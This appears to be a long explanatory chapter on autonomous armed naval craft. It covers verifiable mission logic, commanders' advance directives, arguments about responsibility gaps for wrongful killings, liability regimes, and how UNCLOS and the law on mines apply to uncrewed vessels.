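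The researchers chose their method partly because of a problem with their first underwater vehicle, Phoenix. It used a general form of logical reasoning meant to replace a submarine commander. The reasoning worked at sea, but they realised that they could not, in general, prove it correct for a given mission. Their next vehicle, Aries, used a much simpler design, a finite-state machine, in which the craft is always in one of a fixed number of phases and each outcome leads to a specified next phase. This let them check that every possible course of a mission did what they intended. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS AUV Workbench* presents this exhaustive testing before departure as a main advantage of the approach.

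When the researchers turned to more powerful craft, they added ethical constraints, which required changing the logic to give each phase three possible outcomes. Success leads to the next phase, and failure leads to a recovery phase. The third outcome, exception, covers cases such as the actual or imminent violation of an ethical constraint, and it can lead to a phase in which the craft holds and awaits instructions. If no phase repeats, a mission of eight phases has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, possible sequences, and a computer can try them all quickly. Repetition would make the number unlimited, so every loop needs a condition that ends it, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts.

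Analysts divide a mission into phases and write down the goal of each and any constraints, such as safe zones or periods when the craft may act. They put the orders into a structured language that both officers and machines can read. Software then turns the orders into a network of simple statements about goals, constraints and the vehicle, and searches it for contradictions and missing prerequisites. This check ought to reject an order that allows the craft to attack before it has identified anything. The team runs the mission in simulation, and an officer approves it only if they can honestly say they understand it. Brutzman and colleagues also propose that craft earn qualifications, as sailors do, starting with recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard and ending with using force against a deceptive enemy.

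### The false warship

In the hardest example from Brutzman and colleagues, an adversary tries to trick an armed uncrewed craft that is patrolling the perimeter of a naval task force. The adversary has arranged for a friendly or neutral hospital ship to give off the electromagnetic signature of a warship, such as its radar emissions. Brutzman and colleagues run the mission with two sets of orders.

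With the first set, the craft senses, decides and acts. It detects the threatening signals and attacks, with no step for identifying their source. It therefore attacks a hospital ship, which the paper calls a war crime.

The second set follows a cycle that the American air force strategist John Boyd described as observe, orient, decide and act:

1. In the observe phase, the craft detects the same signals.
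2. In the orient phase, it classifies the source as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and compares the signals with its other information. This comparison is supposed to expose the trick, since a hospital ship should not be emitting like a warship.
3. In the decide phase, the craft reaches a constraint. A human must confirm the classification and authorise lethal force, and since nobody has done so, it may not attack.
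4. In the act phase, it reports the threat and begins to search for whoever is really responsible.

The contrast is a little unfair, because few people would defend a craft that fires at a radio signal without identifying the source. The authors wrote both the trick and the step that detects it, so the simulation illustrates how the constraints work but can't show how often a real craft would detect a real deception.

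Software can prove that no path through the orders leads to an attack on a contact that the craft has classified as neutral, but not that the craft will classify a hospital ship as neutral, because that depends on sensors, weather and the adversary's skill. Brutzman and colleagues keep AI out of the top level of control because they know how easily pattern recognition goes wrong. But carrying out even simple, provable orders still depends on a person or machine identifying each contact.

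The third step requires human approval. When an officer gives it at the time, this is ordinary control with a human in the loop, and it needs a communications link. The report also allows supervisors to authorise critical steps in advance, with the craft storing the permission in its memory. If an officer had done that here, the last safeguard would be gone, and the hospital ship's survival would depend entirely on the comparison in the second step. Written constraints are therefore most reassuring when they require the craft to ask first, which is also when they do least to replace a human at the time.

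### Directives on the medical model

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that a commander could take responsibility in advance for decisions that a craft will make when it cannot contact a human. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, bases the proposal on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient sets out which treatments they would accept or refuse if they later became unable to decide. The commander would prepare and sign a similar document, called an advance control directive, before an autonomous system leaves.

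The directive would describe what the craft can do and where it is vulnerable, the conditions in which it may operate, and the missions the commander authorises. It would set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations that apply, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of a damaged craft, and the records the craft must keep for later review.

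Devitt holds that signing such a document does not by itself make commanders morally responsible. They must also act freely, know the circumstances and be capable of acting on their intentions. A commander who was given partial information to serve someone else's agenda would not meet these conditions. So she wants commanders to spend many hours in simulation with legal, technical and operational experts before they write anything. The simulation would let them think through a mission at a human pace, even though the craft would later act at its own. It would slow events down for a craft that acts too fast for people, and speed them up for an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks, because people lose concentration when they watch something very slow.

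This answers one complaint about rubber-stamping rather well, because an officer who has spent days on a directive has probably thought harder about the use of force than one who has 30 seconds to approve it. Devitt claims only that if a particular use of autonomous weapons is justified, it ought to have a directive behind it. She does not argue that such weapons are justified, and her examples are uncontroversial, such as robots that look for trapped miners.

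Devitt reports that advance care directives, which have existed since the 1970s, have helped in some medical settings, for example with dementia patients, but that there is a great deal of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and conversations held months earlier rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that an autonomous system differs from a patient because its owner can limit it to a few functions and it won't change its mind about the agreement.

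That reply deals with only half of the difficulty. A craft can follow its instructions perfectly, but the boats, weather and people around it are no more predictable than an illness. The commander is also taking a risk with other people's bodies, whereas a patient who signs a directive takes a risk with her own. Her consent provides much of the moral justification for following the directive, but the four people in the fast boat have agreed to nothing. A commander's directive can make the commander answerable, but it gives the people in the boat no reason to accept the result.

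### When the orders don't fit

In the invented case of the platform, suppose the owner has given the patrol craft checked orders of this kind. The craft must warn an approaching boat, block its path if it doesn't answer, and fire only with approval from shore. The link has failed, so the craft can't get approval. Then one of the four people in the boat stands up and holds something over her head. It could be a child, a bundle of explosives or a lifejacket.

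If the craft's software detects that its orders don't cover an object, the mission logic can treat the event as an exception, and the craft stops and waits. This is an advantage of having exception as a third outcome. But the software may instead put the object into one of its existing categories, such as "weapon", and carry on as if its orders covered it. The mission log then shows a string of successes and no exception. Testing every path through the orders won't reveal this problem, because each path is correct for the category in which it starts.

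A commander can respond by writing longer orders, and Devitt expects that orders for machines will have to list many more options than orders for people. But she also quotes Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that no model can be one on which a commander can always rely. Her example is the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. The soldiers there could depart from the plan, but if a commander gave an uncrewed craft similar freedom, the proof that it never does anything forbidden would no longer hold. It is hard to see how the same part of the software could both follow fully checked orders and improvise well.

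That seems a reason to choose the checked orders for the use of lethal force, and to keep them narrow. An officer can foresee fairly well what will happen if a craft may fire only at missiles in a marked area for the next two hours. She can foresee much less if it may fire at "hostile vessels" for three weeks, and her foresight would be an odd basis for holding her responsible for cases she never imagined. She may still be to blame for sending the craft out with such a vague instruction.

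### Whether doing nothing is neutral

Every set of orders needs a default for when no other order applies or nobody answers the craft. For decisions about lethal force, the cautious default is often to withdraw or hold still. If the craft in the invented case fires on smugglers, their deaths can't be undone, but if it waits, someone may still find another way to stop an attack. Many people also think that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. These are good reasons for a default of restraint, but restraint isn't neutral, because it may let an attack succeed.

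Brutzman and colleagues describe a simple case without weapons, in which a craft finds a lifeboat far from any ship, stays with it, and sends out its position until someone else takes over. They note that the craft's controller must specify in advance what it should do if communication fails. Returning to port by default would still be an action with consequences, because the craft would leave the people in the lifeboat alone and rescuers would lose track of where they are.

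Brutzman and colleagues also mention the attack on the USS Cole, an American destroyer, in Yemen in October 2000. Suicide bombers detonated a small boat full of explosives alongside the ship, killing 17 sailors. The researchers say the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response as the boat approached. Those rules were also a kind of default, and they presumably protected many harmless boats in other harbours. Any judgement of the rules should consider both effects, although there is no incident to investigate when a harmless boat is spared.

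Devitt makes the general point that commanders must take responsibility for what their craft fail to do as well as for what they do. This is especially true of craft used as guards. The crew of a passing yacht who fail to stop an attack on the platform have arguably done no wrong, since they never undertook to protect anyone. The owner of the patrol craft did undertake to protect the workers on the platform, and may have sent the crewed guard boat home because the craft was there. The workers were relying on the craft, and if it sails off when the link fails, they are worse off than if the owner had never bought it.

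Attackers can also exploit a known default. If the craft withdraws whenever it loses contact, anyone with a jammer can send it away. Making it fire whenever it loses contact would remove that weakness but would be far worse, because storms and broken antennas also cut links, and the boats nearby at those times are mostly harmless. The owner has better options than either. The craft could stay where it is, keep its lights on the approaching boat, and sound its siren to give the workers time to take shelter. It could also keep recording so that investigators can establish what happened.

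Brutzman and colleagues describe a mission against pirates in which the craft may run low on ammunition while it protects a merchant ship. It could then fight to the finish or stand in reserve, a choice they call a conundrum for the team. Someone has to decide before the craft sails, and the merchant ship's crew should know what was decided, because they might want to hire guards.

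## Who answers for a wrongful decision

When a craft kills someone wrongly, the officer who wrote its orders is an obvious person to question. But people who ask who is responsible may be asking different things, and the answers often point to different parties. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort out the main senses of the word, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Adapted slightly, their scheme gives five:

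- A party causes a harm if something it did or failed to do was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Machines and storms can be causes in this sense.
- A party has a duty to prevent a harm if its role, the law or ordinary morality requires it to.
- A party owes an explanation if it helped to cause the harm, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result.
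- A party deserves blame if all of that is true and it also fell short of a duty, or of the care that people owe each other.
- A party owes compensation if the law requires it to pay. This can happen to a party that did nothing wrong, such as an employer whose employee was careless.

Software can be a cause of a wrongful decision. Porter and colleagues hold that it can have tasks but can't have duties or be to blame, because it can't choose to act differently.

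After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, no single party bore every kind of responsibility. Captain Rogers authorised the missiles and so helped cause the deaths. The navy gave its explanation in Fogarty's report and disciplined nobody. In 1996 the American government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

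The worry about autonomous weapons is that there may be a cause, a duty and even a payment, but nobody who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. In Simpson and Müller's summary of his view, a gap arises when designers build a system to adapt to its surroundings, because nobody can then fully predict what it will do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons, which Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the classic statement. Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument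 can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody deserves blame for a killing that they could neither control nor foresee.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, its builders and its commander lacked that control and foresight, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
3. It is wrong to use a means of killing if, typically, nobody can deserve blame for the wrongful deaths it causes.
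4. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow considers in turn each party that might be blamed. If the builders warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer takes on the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander gave orders, but those orders did not determine whom the weapon attacked.

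Sparrow argues that blaming the machine makes sense only if punishing it does, and that punishment must make its target suffer in a way that could move us to pity. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow adds that a machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a moral person at risk.

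Sparrow defends the third premise by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing an enemy, we treat that enemy "like vermin", and the dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its reputation suggests. He says that weapons that only find their own way to a target, or pursue it to a limited extent, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The argument therefore probably doesn't apply to the CAPTOR mine, and it may not apply to a patrol boat whose software follows a short list of fixed rules.

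### Whether commanders knowingly accept the risk

The first premise doesn't specify what a person must foresee. A gunner can't know where each long-range shell will land, but we still hold him responsible for the people it kills, because he knew that some shells go astray and fired anyway. A commander who sends out an autonomous craft could be in the same position. Sparrow sets out this reply himself and reports that armed forces prefer it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has since argued that commanders have enough control over such weapons to be responsible for the harm the weapons cause.

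Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery if a weapon's autonomy is only a kind of inaccuracy. But navies want these weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well. He thinks the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier. A child can decide whom to shoot without understanding enough to deserve full blame, and the adult who sent the child does not control the shot.

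Simpson and Müller draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. They think Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone.

This seems right about Kony, but it doesn't cover every commander. An officer is negligent only if she knew, or should have known, that the craft was unfit for the job. If it had passed every reasonable test and she sent it somewhere suitable, she was not negligent, even if it killed a fisherman. The objection therefore leaves a gap only in cases like this one, where everyone took proper care.

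An officer also has to understand a risk to accept it. For *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 naval engineering paper, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues interviewed 20 people from Britain's Ministry of Defence and industry. Most of them confused automated systems with autonomous ones, although they knew equipment such as the Phalanx gun in detail. The paper explains the difference with fire alarms. An automated system follows a prewritten table, so that heat and smoke together set off the alarm and the sprinklers. An autonomous system weighs so many inputs that nobody could look up its decision in a table. In the paper's example, it seals a burning compartment with the engineers inside, to save the ship.

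All the interviewees wanted to be able to raise or lower the level of autonomy. Some described developers who left out manual controls because they expected nobody to need them, then had to add them or abandon the trials. The study is small, its conclusions are preliminary, and the Royal Navy, which employs the lead author, paid for it. The study also includes no answers about blame. It is indirectly relevant to the argument because an officer who thinks she is approving a lookup table has not knowingly accepted the risks of a different kind of system.

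The same paper describes how the Royal Navy assigns risk to named people, called duty holders, so investigators can identify who accepted it. The greater the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder must be, while a ship's captain is accountable for urgent, deliberate breaches of the rules. Spayne and colleagues think this system handles autonomy poorly, because one set of authorities certifies machines and another certifies people, and neither knows how to assess training data. They propose a third kind of certificate, for craft that are "safe to operate itself safely". It would be provisional at first, and the navy could withdraw it at any time. Until something like it exists, a duty holder may accept a risk that nobody in the navy has properly examined.

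### Whether responsibility can be shared

Sparrow considers the builder, the commander and the machine separately and finds that none has enough control to be held responsible. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible, because armed forces already divide responsibility between people who set the conditions and people who act within them. For an armed patrol craft, responsibility could be divided among the minister who authorised the purchase, the admiral who set the rules for using force, and the local commander who chose the patrol area.

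A defender of Sparrow can say that a family who ask who decided to kill their son will be told about an organisation rather than given a person's name. Porter and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands, where so many people influence a system that it becomes very hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. If no one foresaw the killing, it isn't obvious that several people who each failed to foresee it deserve blame together.

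Part of this worry is mistaken, because responsibility is not a fixed total that has to be divided among the people involved. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an existing measure that gives each person a causal share of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's act decisive. Suppose three officers decide by majority vote whether to release a craft, and all three vote yes. One officer's vote would be decisive if one colleague had voted no, so N is 1 and each officer's share is a half. The shares add up to one and a half. If eleven officers all vote yes, N is 5 and each share falls to a sixth, but the total is still more than one.

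The measure concerns causes rather than blame, and it suits a committee better than a person working with a machine, a case for which Douer and Meyer reject it. But it shows that even when everyone signed, each signature may have had more than a negligible effect. Schulzke's proposal works best if the armed force writes down who is responsible for what before the craft sails. If it does so only after a death, everyone listed has a reason to blame someone else.

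### Whether a failure rate can be acceptable

Simpson and Müller reject the third premise, that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be blamed for its wrongful killings. They start with the example of a bridge, which engineers design to withstand certain loads and floods, and whose design an inspector checks. If the bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, the engineer or the inspector is to blame. If it collapses because a driver took a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, and we don't conclude that building it was wrong.

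Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set a standard for how reliably a weapon must spare civilians. The authorities would be to blame for setting no standard, engineers for building a weapon that falls short of it, and commanders for using the weapon outside its limits. If all of them did their part, some deaths might remain for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than human forces would, and at as little risk as technology allows. They also separate blame from compensation. A company that sells a valuable malaria drug, for example, may owe money to the rare patient it badly harms, without having done wrong by selling it.

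A good reply from Sparrow's side is that a flood doesn't select anybody, whereas the weapon selected this man and fired at him. The regulator can answer for the failure rate, but the family wants to know who made the decision about him, and citing a low rate shows little respect for someone harmed by one of the failures.

In practice, the harder problem is enforcement. One wrongful death can't show whether a weapon meets its standard, just as one patient's hallucinations can't show whether a drug is safe enough. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Singapore's trials, it takes about 300 consecutive engagements without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 100 is wrongful. A patrol craft that fires once in several years will never build up that record, so the evidence has to come from staged tests. Simpson and Müller's defence therefore covers only weapons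 for which somebody has set a standard, tested the weapon against it realistically and punished those who ignored the standard.

### Whether human control is the only answer

Schulzke proposed the chain of command as an answer to responsibility gaps, Simpson and Müller proposed enforced standards, and Himmelreich defended the responsibility of commanders. Albrecht and colleagues later wrote, in 2025, that meaningful human control is "the only answer" anyone has developed so far. That claim is false if taken literally, and their paper's bibliography includes none of the three earlier works.

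A more charitable reading is that only human control gives us a person who deserves blame for the particular decision, not just for a policy. That is a real difference, but even human control doesn't guarantee that there is such a person. Sparrow points out that a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may not be responsible for the computer's mistake, even though the pilot pulled the trigger.

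Douer and Meyer try to measure how much a person in the loop contributes. Their measure is roughly the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the automation did. Suppose software recommends firing at half of all contacts and holding fire at the rest, and an operator overturns one in 20 of each kind of recommendation. The uncertainty about whether the weapon fires is one bit, and 0.29 bits remain once we know the recommendation, so the operator's share is 29 per cent. An operator who always agrees has a share of zero. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when the human has major functions, and that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading.

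The measure captures only how much the operator influences the outcome, so an operator who checks every recommendation carefully and finds them all correct also scores zero. It also assumes full knowledge of how the human and the automation behave. Still, it weakens the charitable version of the claim. Human control closes the responsibility gap when the person can change the outcome, but otherwise it may only identify someone to blame.

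### A crewless ship and a collision

Porter and colleagues test their scheme on an invented accident. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it will collide with a crewed vessel. Before the operator can act, the link fails and the ship's own collision-avoidance system takes over. Heavy rain and salt on the poorly maintained camera lenses prevent the software from classifying the other vessel in time. The other crew expect the ship to give way, as the collision regulations require, and their tracking equipment shows its position, course and speed but not what it will do next. By the time they realise it won't give way, they can't get clear, and several of them die.

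For simplicity, Porter and colleagues assume that every company involved, and the operator, had a legal duty to prevent its part of the chain of events. The other kinds of responsibility fall unevenly:

| Party | Part in causing the deaths | Blame | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications provider | The link failed | Only if it neglected the service | Possible, if it breached a duty |
| Remote operator | Sent no signal to change course | None for the signal; some if the operator could have warned the other crew and did not | Possible, for a missing warning |
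| Shipowner | Left the cameras poorly maintained | Plausible, since the danger was foreseeable | Possible, for negligence |
| Ship manufacturer | Judged the collision-avoidance system safe | Plausible, if it should have foreseen that the software's limits could be fatal | Pays, in the authors' version |
| Collision-avoidance software | Failed to classify the other vessel | None | None |

The owner and the manufacturer also owe the families an explanation, as they probably could have foreseen the danger and acted differently. The manufacturer pays because the families win a claim against it for negligence or a defective product. Porter and colleagues note that tracing the software's failure back to a person may be extremely complicated, so a lawyer may be tempted to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras. The party that pays may therefore be the one whose fault is easiest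 to prove, even if another party was more at fault.

Under English law, some of the parties might also be prosecuted, for example for gross negligence manslaughter or for operating a ship unsafely. If a ship breaks the collision regulations, its owner is criminally liable even without a guilty state of mind, unless the owner took all reasonable precautions.

### The patrol craft

The same method gives a different result for the craft guarding the platform. Suppose its owner now allows it to fire without approval when the link is down, provided the software puts the probability of an attack above an engagement threshold of 90 per cent. The unlit boat, which has a dead battery, approaches. The software estimates 92 per cent, and the craft fires, killing three of the four fishermen aboard.

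The software, the failed link, the dead battery and the owner's settings all helped to cause the deaths. Helping to cause a harm isn't enough to deserve blame, since a battery can't be blamed for anything. The operator on shore could not stop the shot and isn't to blame for it, though she may be if she knew that the link was failing and told nobody. Anyone who jammed the link on purpose would also deserve some of the blame.

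Unlike the cargo ship in the collision, which failed at its task, the patrol craft may have done exactly what its owner set it to do. If the software's estimates are accurate, eight in every 100 boats that it rates as 92 per cent likely to be a threat are harmless. The owner could not have foreseen the death of these particular fishermen, but could have foreseen that the setting would sooner or later kill people like them. The owner therefore owes an explanation, which has to defend the threshold rather than describe a malfunction. Whether the owner also deserves blame depends on whether 90 per cent was a defensible choice.

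If the builder chose the threshold and did not explain it to the owner, much of the responsibility moves to the builder. If the software was overconfident, and half of the boats it rated 92 per cent likely to be a threat were harmless, responsibility depends on who tested it. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller here than Sparrow's argument suggests. It is widest if nobody chose the threshold deliberately, for instance because the owner left a default setting unchanged.

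### What the law can reach

Three legal regimes might apply, and each has gaps. The first, command responsibility, makes a military superior criminally liable for her forces' crimes if she knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't be that subordinate because it can't intend anything. A commander who knowingly sends a craft to attack civilians is guilty in her own right, but the doctrine offers little basis for holding a commander liable if she was merely careless about a setting.

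Under the law of state responsibility, a state must make reparation when one of its organs, such as its navy, breaches international law. Nobody has to prove which officer was at fault, so the law is useful when no individual can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous craft did. But it doesn't make any individual answerable, and the victims' state normally has to bring the claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down the year before, and the two governments settled seven years later. If a private company owns the patrol craft, the craft's conduct usually isn't attributed to the state.

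Product liability lets victims claim from the manufacturer of a defective product, in many countries without proving carelessness. It does not cover harm from a product that worked as intended on a setting the buyer chose. It may also fail in military cases. Relatives of some of the airliner's passengers sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. The fishermen's families would have a better chance against a private owner in peacetime, since they could also sue for ordinary negligence.

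### The nearest person

If these routes are slow or closed, the operator is the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash, because the operator absorbs blame for the failure of a system that he or she barely controlled.

Porter and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge the company, despite well-documented engineering failures. The driver had been negligent, so there were grounds to blame her, but it was unfair that she alone carried the criminal liability.

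When an autonomous craft makes a wrongful decision at sea, the supervisor on shore risks being blamed unfairly. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty is fair only if it is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available, and doesn't conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to stop every wrongful shot by ten boats, over a link that may fail, isn't achievable. If the supervisor's employer also rewards speed, the duties conflict. According to Albrecht and colleagues, a working group of the International Maritime Organization wants every autonomous ship to have a human master who is responsible for it. The master would also risk unfair blame without working means to intervene.

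### Evidence at sea

All of these judgements depend on finding out what happened, which is unusually hard at sea. A craft that sinks may take its log with it. Nobody was aboard to testify, and the people in the other boat may be dead or suspects whom investigators don't believe. Tärnholm and Liwång want every decision to be traceable to a person who considered its morality and understood the technology. Yet the armed underwater vehicle in their example reports only after its three-week mission. If it never returns, its navy may not know that it attacked the wrong ship.

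Large merchant ships carry voyage data recorders, and newer ones include a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks. Owners could fit similar recorders to armed craft. A recording could show what the camera captured, how the software classified it and which settings applied, though not necessarily the reason for that classification. The owner would have a strong stake in what the recording contained, so someone independent should be able to recover and read it.

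The parties may also be in different countries, with the craft built in one, registered in another (its flag state) and operated from a third. After a collision on the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) generally lets only the flag state, or the accused person's own state, prosecute the master or anyone else in the ship's service. The rule was written with people on board in mind, and it is unsettled whether an operator ashore is in the ship's service, let alone a programmer who has since left the company. A warship on the high seas is immune from the jurisdiction of every state except its own, so a navy whose craft killed foreign fishermen there might hold the only log and answer only to its own country's courts.

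## What the law requires of a craft without a crew

That immunity belongs to warships, and the usual definition of a warship includes a crew. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether an armed craft with nobody aboard can be one. It might instead be an ordinary government ship, or a weapon like a torpedo, which has no right of navigation.

The rules come from treaties and customary law, which bind states, and from policies, which a government sets for its own forces and can rewrite. Public debate often confuses these with each other and with proposals, which bind nobody. Many states and campaigners propose requiring a person to decide before a weapon fires, and some governments have policies fairly close to that, but no treaty in force contains such a rule.

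### What depends on the label

In December 2016, the Chinese navy took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea while the survey ship that had launched it was trying to recover it. The glider was unarmed and collected data about seawater. The Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China called it an unidentified device that might have endangered shipping, and returned it five days later. The classification mattered because no state may seize another's immune vessel, whereas a sailor who finds unknown equipment adrift has some excuse for retrieving it.

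Warships also have powers that most ships lack. Under UNCLOS, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if it reasonably suspects piracy, and may seize a pirate ship. Military aircraft and other clearly marked government ships can do this too, if their state has authorised them. In war, by long custom, the only ships that may attack the enemy or capture merchant vessels are warships. In return, the enemy may sink a warship without warning.

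A craft that is a vessel but not a warship can cross the high seas freely. It can also pass through another country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, as long as it doesn't threaten that country's peace or security. According to the legal writer Andrew Henderson, cited by Sparrow and Lucas, an uncrewed underwater vehicle must surface for such a passage, show lights and make sound signals. Sparrow and Lucas think coastal states have reason to be more suspicious of uncrewed craft than of crewed ones, because a government will more readily send a craft into danger if nobody aboard can be killed or captured.

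A weapon has no rights of navigation. The law requires the person who releases it to make sure that it attacks only lawful targets.

In 2016, Sparrow and Lucas described an emerging consensus among lawyers that autonomous craft above a certain size are vessels. They added that a remotely piloted craft might count as an extension of the ship that controls it, while one capable of long autonomous operation is a separate vessel. It makes more sense to classify a craft by what its owner built it to do than by who is steering it at the time. Otherwise, a patrol boat that lost its link would change from part of its mother ship into a separate vessel, and might gain or lose legal powers as a result.

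States have not agreed on how the law should classify a craft without a crew. Nasu and Letts, in *Legal Characterization of LAMS*, treat lethal autonomous maritime systems as a hybrid that could legally be a warship, a torpedo or a naval mine, and examine what each classification would mean in peacetime navigation and in war. They regard the uncertainty as a significant deficiency in the law that could have strategic and operational consequences.

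The war in the Black Sea has since made the classification harder. From 2022, Ukraine attacked Russian warships with remotely steered uncrewed boats that exploded on contact. It is natural to call these boats weapons, since they do the job of a torpedo. Ukraine later put missiles on some of its boats and said they had shot down Russian aircraft. A boat that fires a missile and returns to base looks much more like a small warship, even if it has the same hull.

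### What makes a ship a warship

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship. The definition has four parts besides the requirement that the thing be a ship, a word that the convention leaves undefined:

- The ship must belong to a state's armed forces. An uncrewed craft can meet this condition easily, but one that an oil company owns can't.
- It must bear external marks that show its nationality as a warship. A surface craft can carry them. An underwater vehicle can too, although nobody will see them while it is submerged, which is equally true of a crewed submarine.
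- It must be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears on the service list. The article does not specify where the officer has to be, so an officer on shore could qualify.
- It must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

Most of the difficulty comes from the requirement that a warship be manned. Read literally, it excludes any ship with nobody aboard, however heavily armed. A navy that wanted warship status for a large uncrewed vessel would have to put sailors on it or persuade other states to change the definition.

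The rival reading relies on the purpose of the clause. In 1856, the main European powers agreed to abolish privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. A treaty of 1907 then set conditions for turning merchant ships into warships, including military discipline for the crew, and Article 29 uses much of the same language. The requirement therefore helped to separate a state's disciplined forces from private adventurers. A craft without a crew has no one aboard who could be undisciplined, and if naval personnel operate it from shore, the purpose of the clause is arguably met.

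International law gives some support to each side. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must start from the ordinary meaning of the words, but read them in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The way states apply a treaty also counts if it shows that they agree on its meaning. The purposive reading seems better for a craft that uniformed operators supervise continuously. It is harder to apply to one that spends three weeks out of contact, where the "crew" would have to be whoever prepared its orders. Imura's view that human control can lie in the programming might help a navy argue that these people count as a crew, but programmers often work for a contractor and are not under military discipline.

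In 2022, the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee reviewed UNCLOS and listed autonomous vessels among the new technologies that fit poorly within a treaty negotiated in the 1970s. The committee can urge the British government to adopt a particular interpretation, but it can't settle the treaty's meaning.

### A master and officers

A vessel that does not qualify as a warship would still be subject to the ordinary duties of ships. Article 94 of UNCLOS requires each flag state to ensure that every ship is "in the charge of a master and officers who possess appropriate qualifications", and that the crew's qualifications and numbers are appropriate for the type of ship and its equipment.

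An uncrewed craft can probably meet the requirement about the crew, since the appropriate number aboard may be zero for some equipment. The requirement for a master is stricter because every ship must have one. The master and officers must also know the international rules on safety and collisions, and the flag state must exercise jurisdiction over them, which makes sense only if they are people. As with the naval officer in Article 29, the text doesn't say they have to be on the ship. A qualified master on shore could therefore satisfy Article 94, provided the ship is really in that person's charge.

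It is uncertain how much influence a master must have over a ship to have "charge" of it. A master who can see the ship's sensor data and stop the ship plainly has charge of it, but one who is only named on a form for 40 ships may not.

### Testing the comparison with mines

Some of these difficulties disappear if an armed craft counts as a weapon rather than a vessel, because a weapon needs no master. But the craft would then be subject to the law on weapons. Sparrow and Lucas raise the possibility that armed autonomous underwater vehicles are in effect sophisticated drifting mines, and that the law should prohibit them for that reason.

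The main treaty is the Eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which is still in force. It forbids states from laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed. The convention covers mines that explode on contact, but many modern ones respond to sound or magnetism. The San Remo Manual of 1994, in which experts restated the law of naval warfare, extends the one-hour limit to free-floating mines in general. The manual doesn't bind states, though many navies consult it.

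Tärnholm and Liwång imagine an armed underwater vehicle that spends three weeks near an enemy harbour without human contact. If the rule on drifting mines applies, the vehicle must disarm itself an hour after its navy ceases to control it. The mission is therefore impossible if control ends when the last message gets through. If the navy controls the vehicle for as long as it follows its programmed orders, the time limit never starts.

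Neither result fits the purpose of the rule very well. A drifting mine is dangerous because the current carries it until nobody knows where it is. A vehicle that navigates reliably and stays in its assigned area is closer to an anchored mine. It comes to resemble a drifting mine when it can no longer tell where it is or hold its position. A sensible rule based on the old one would require the vehicle to disarm at that point, rather than whenever its link drops.

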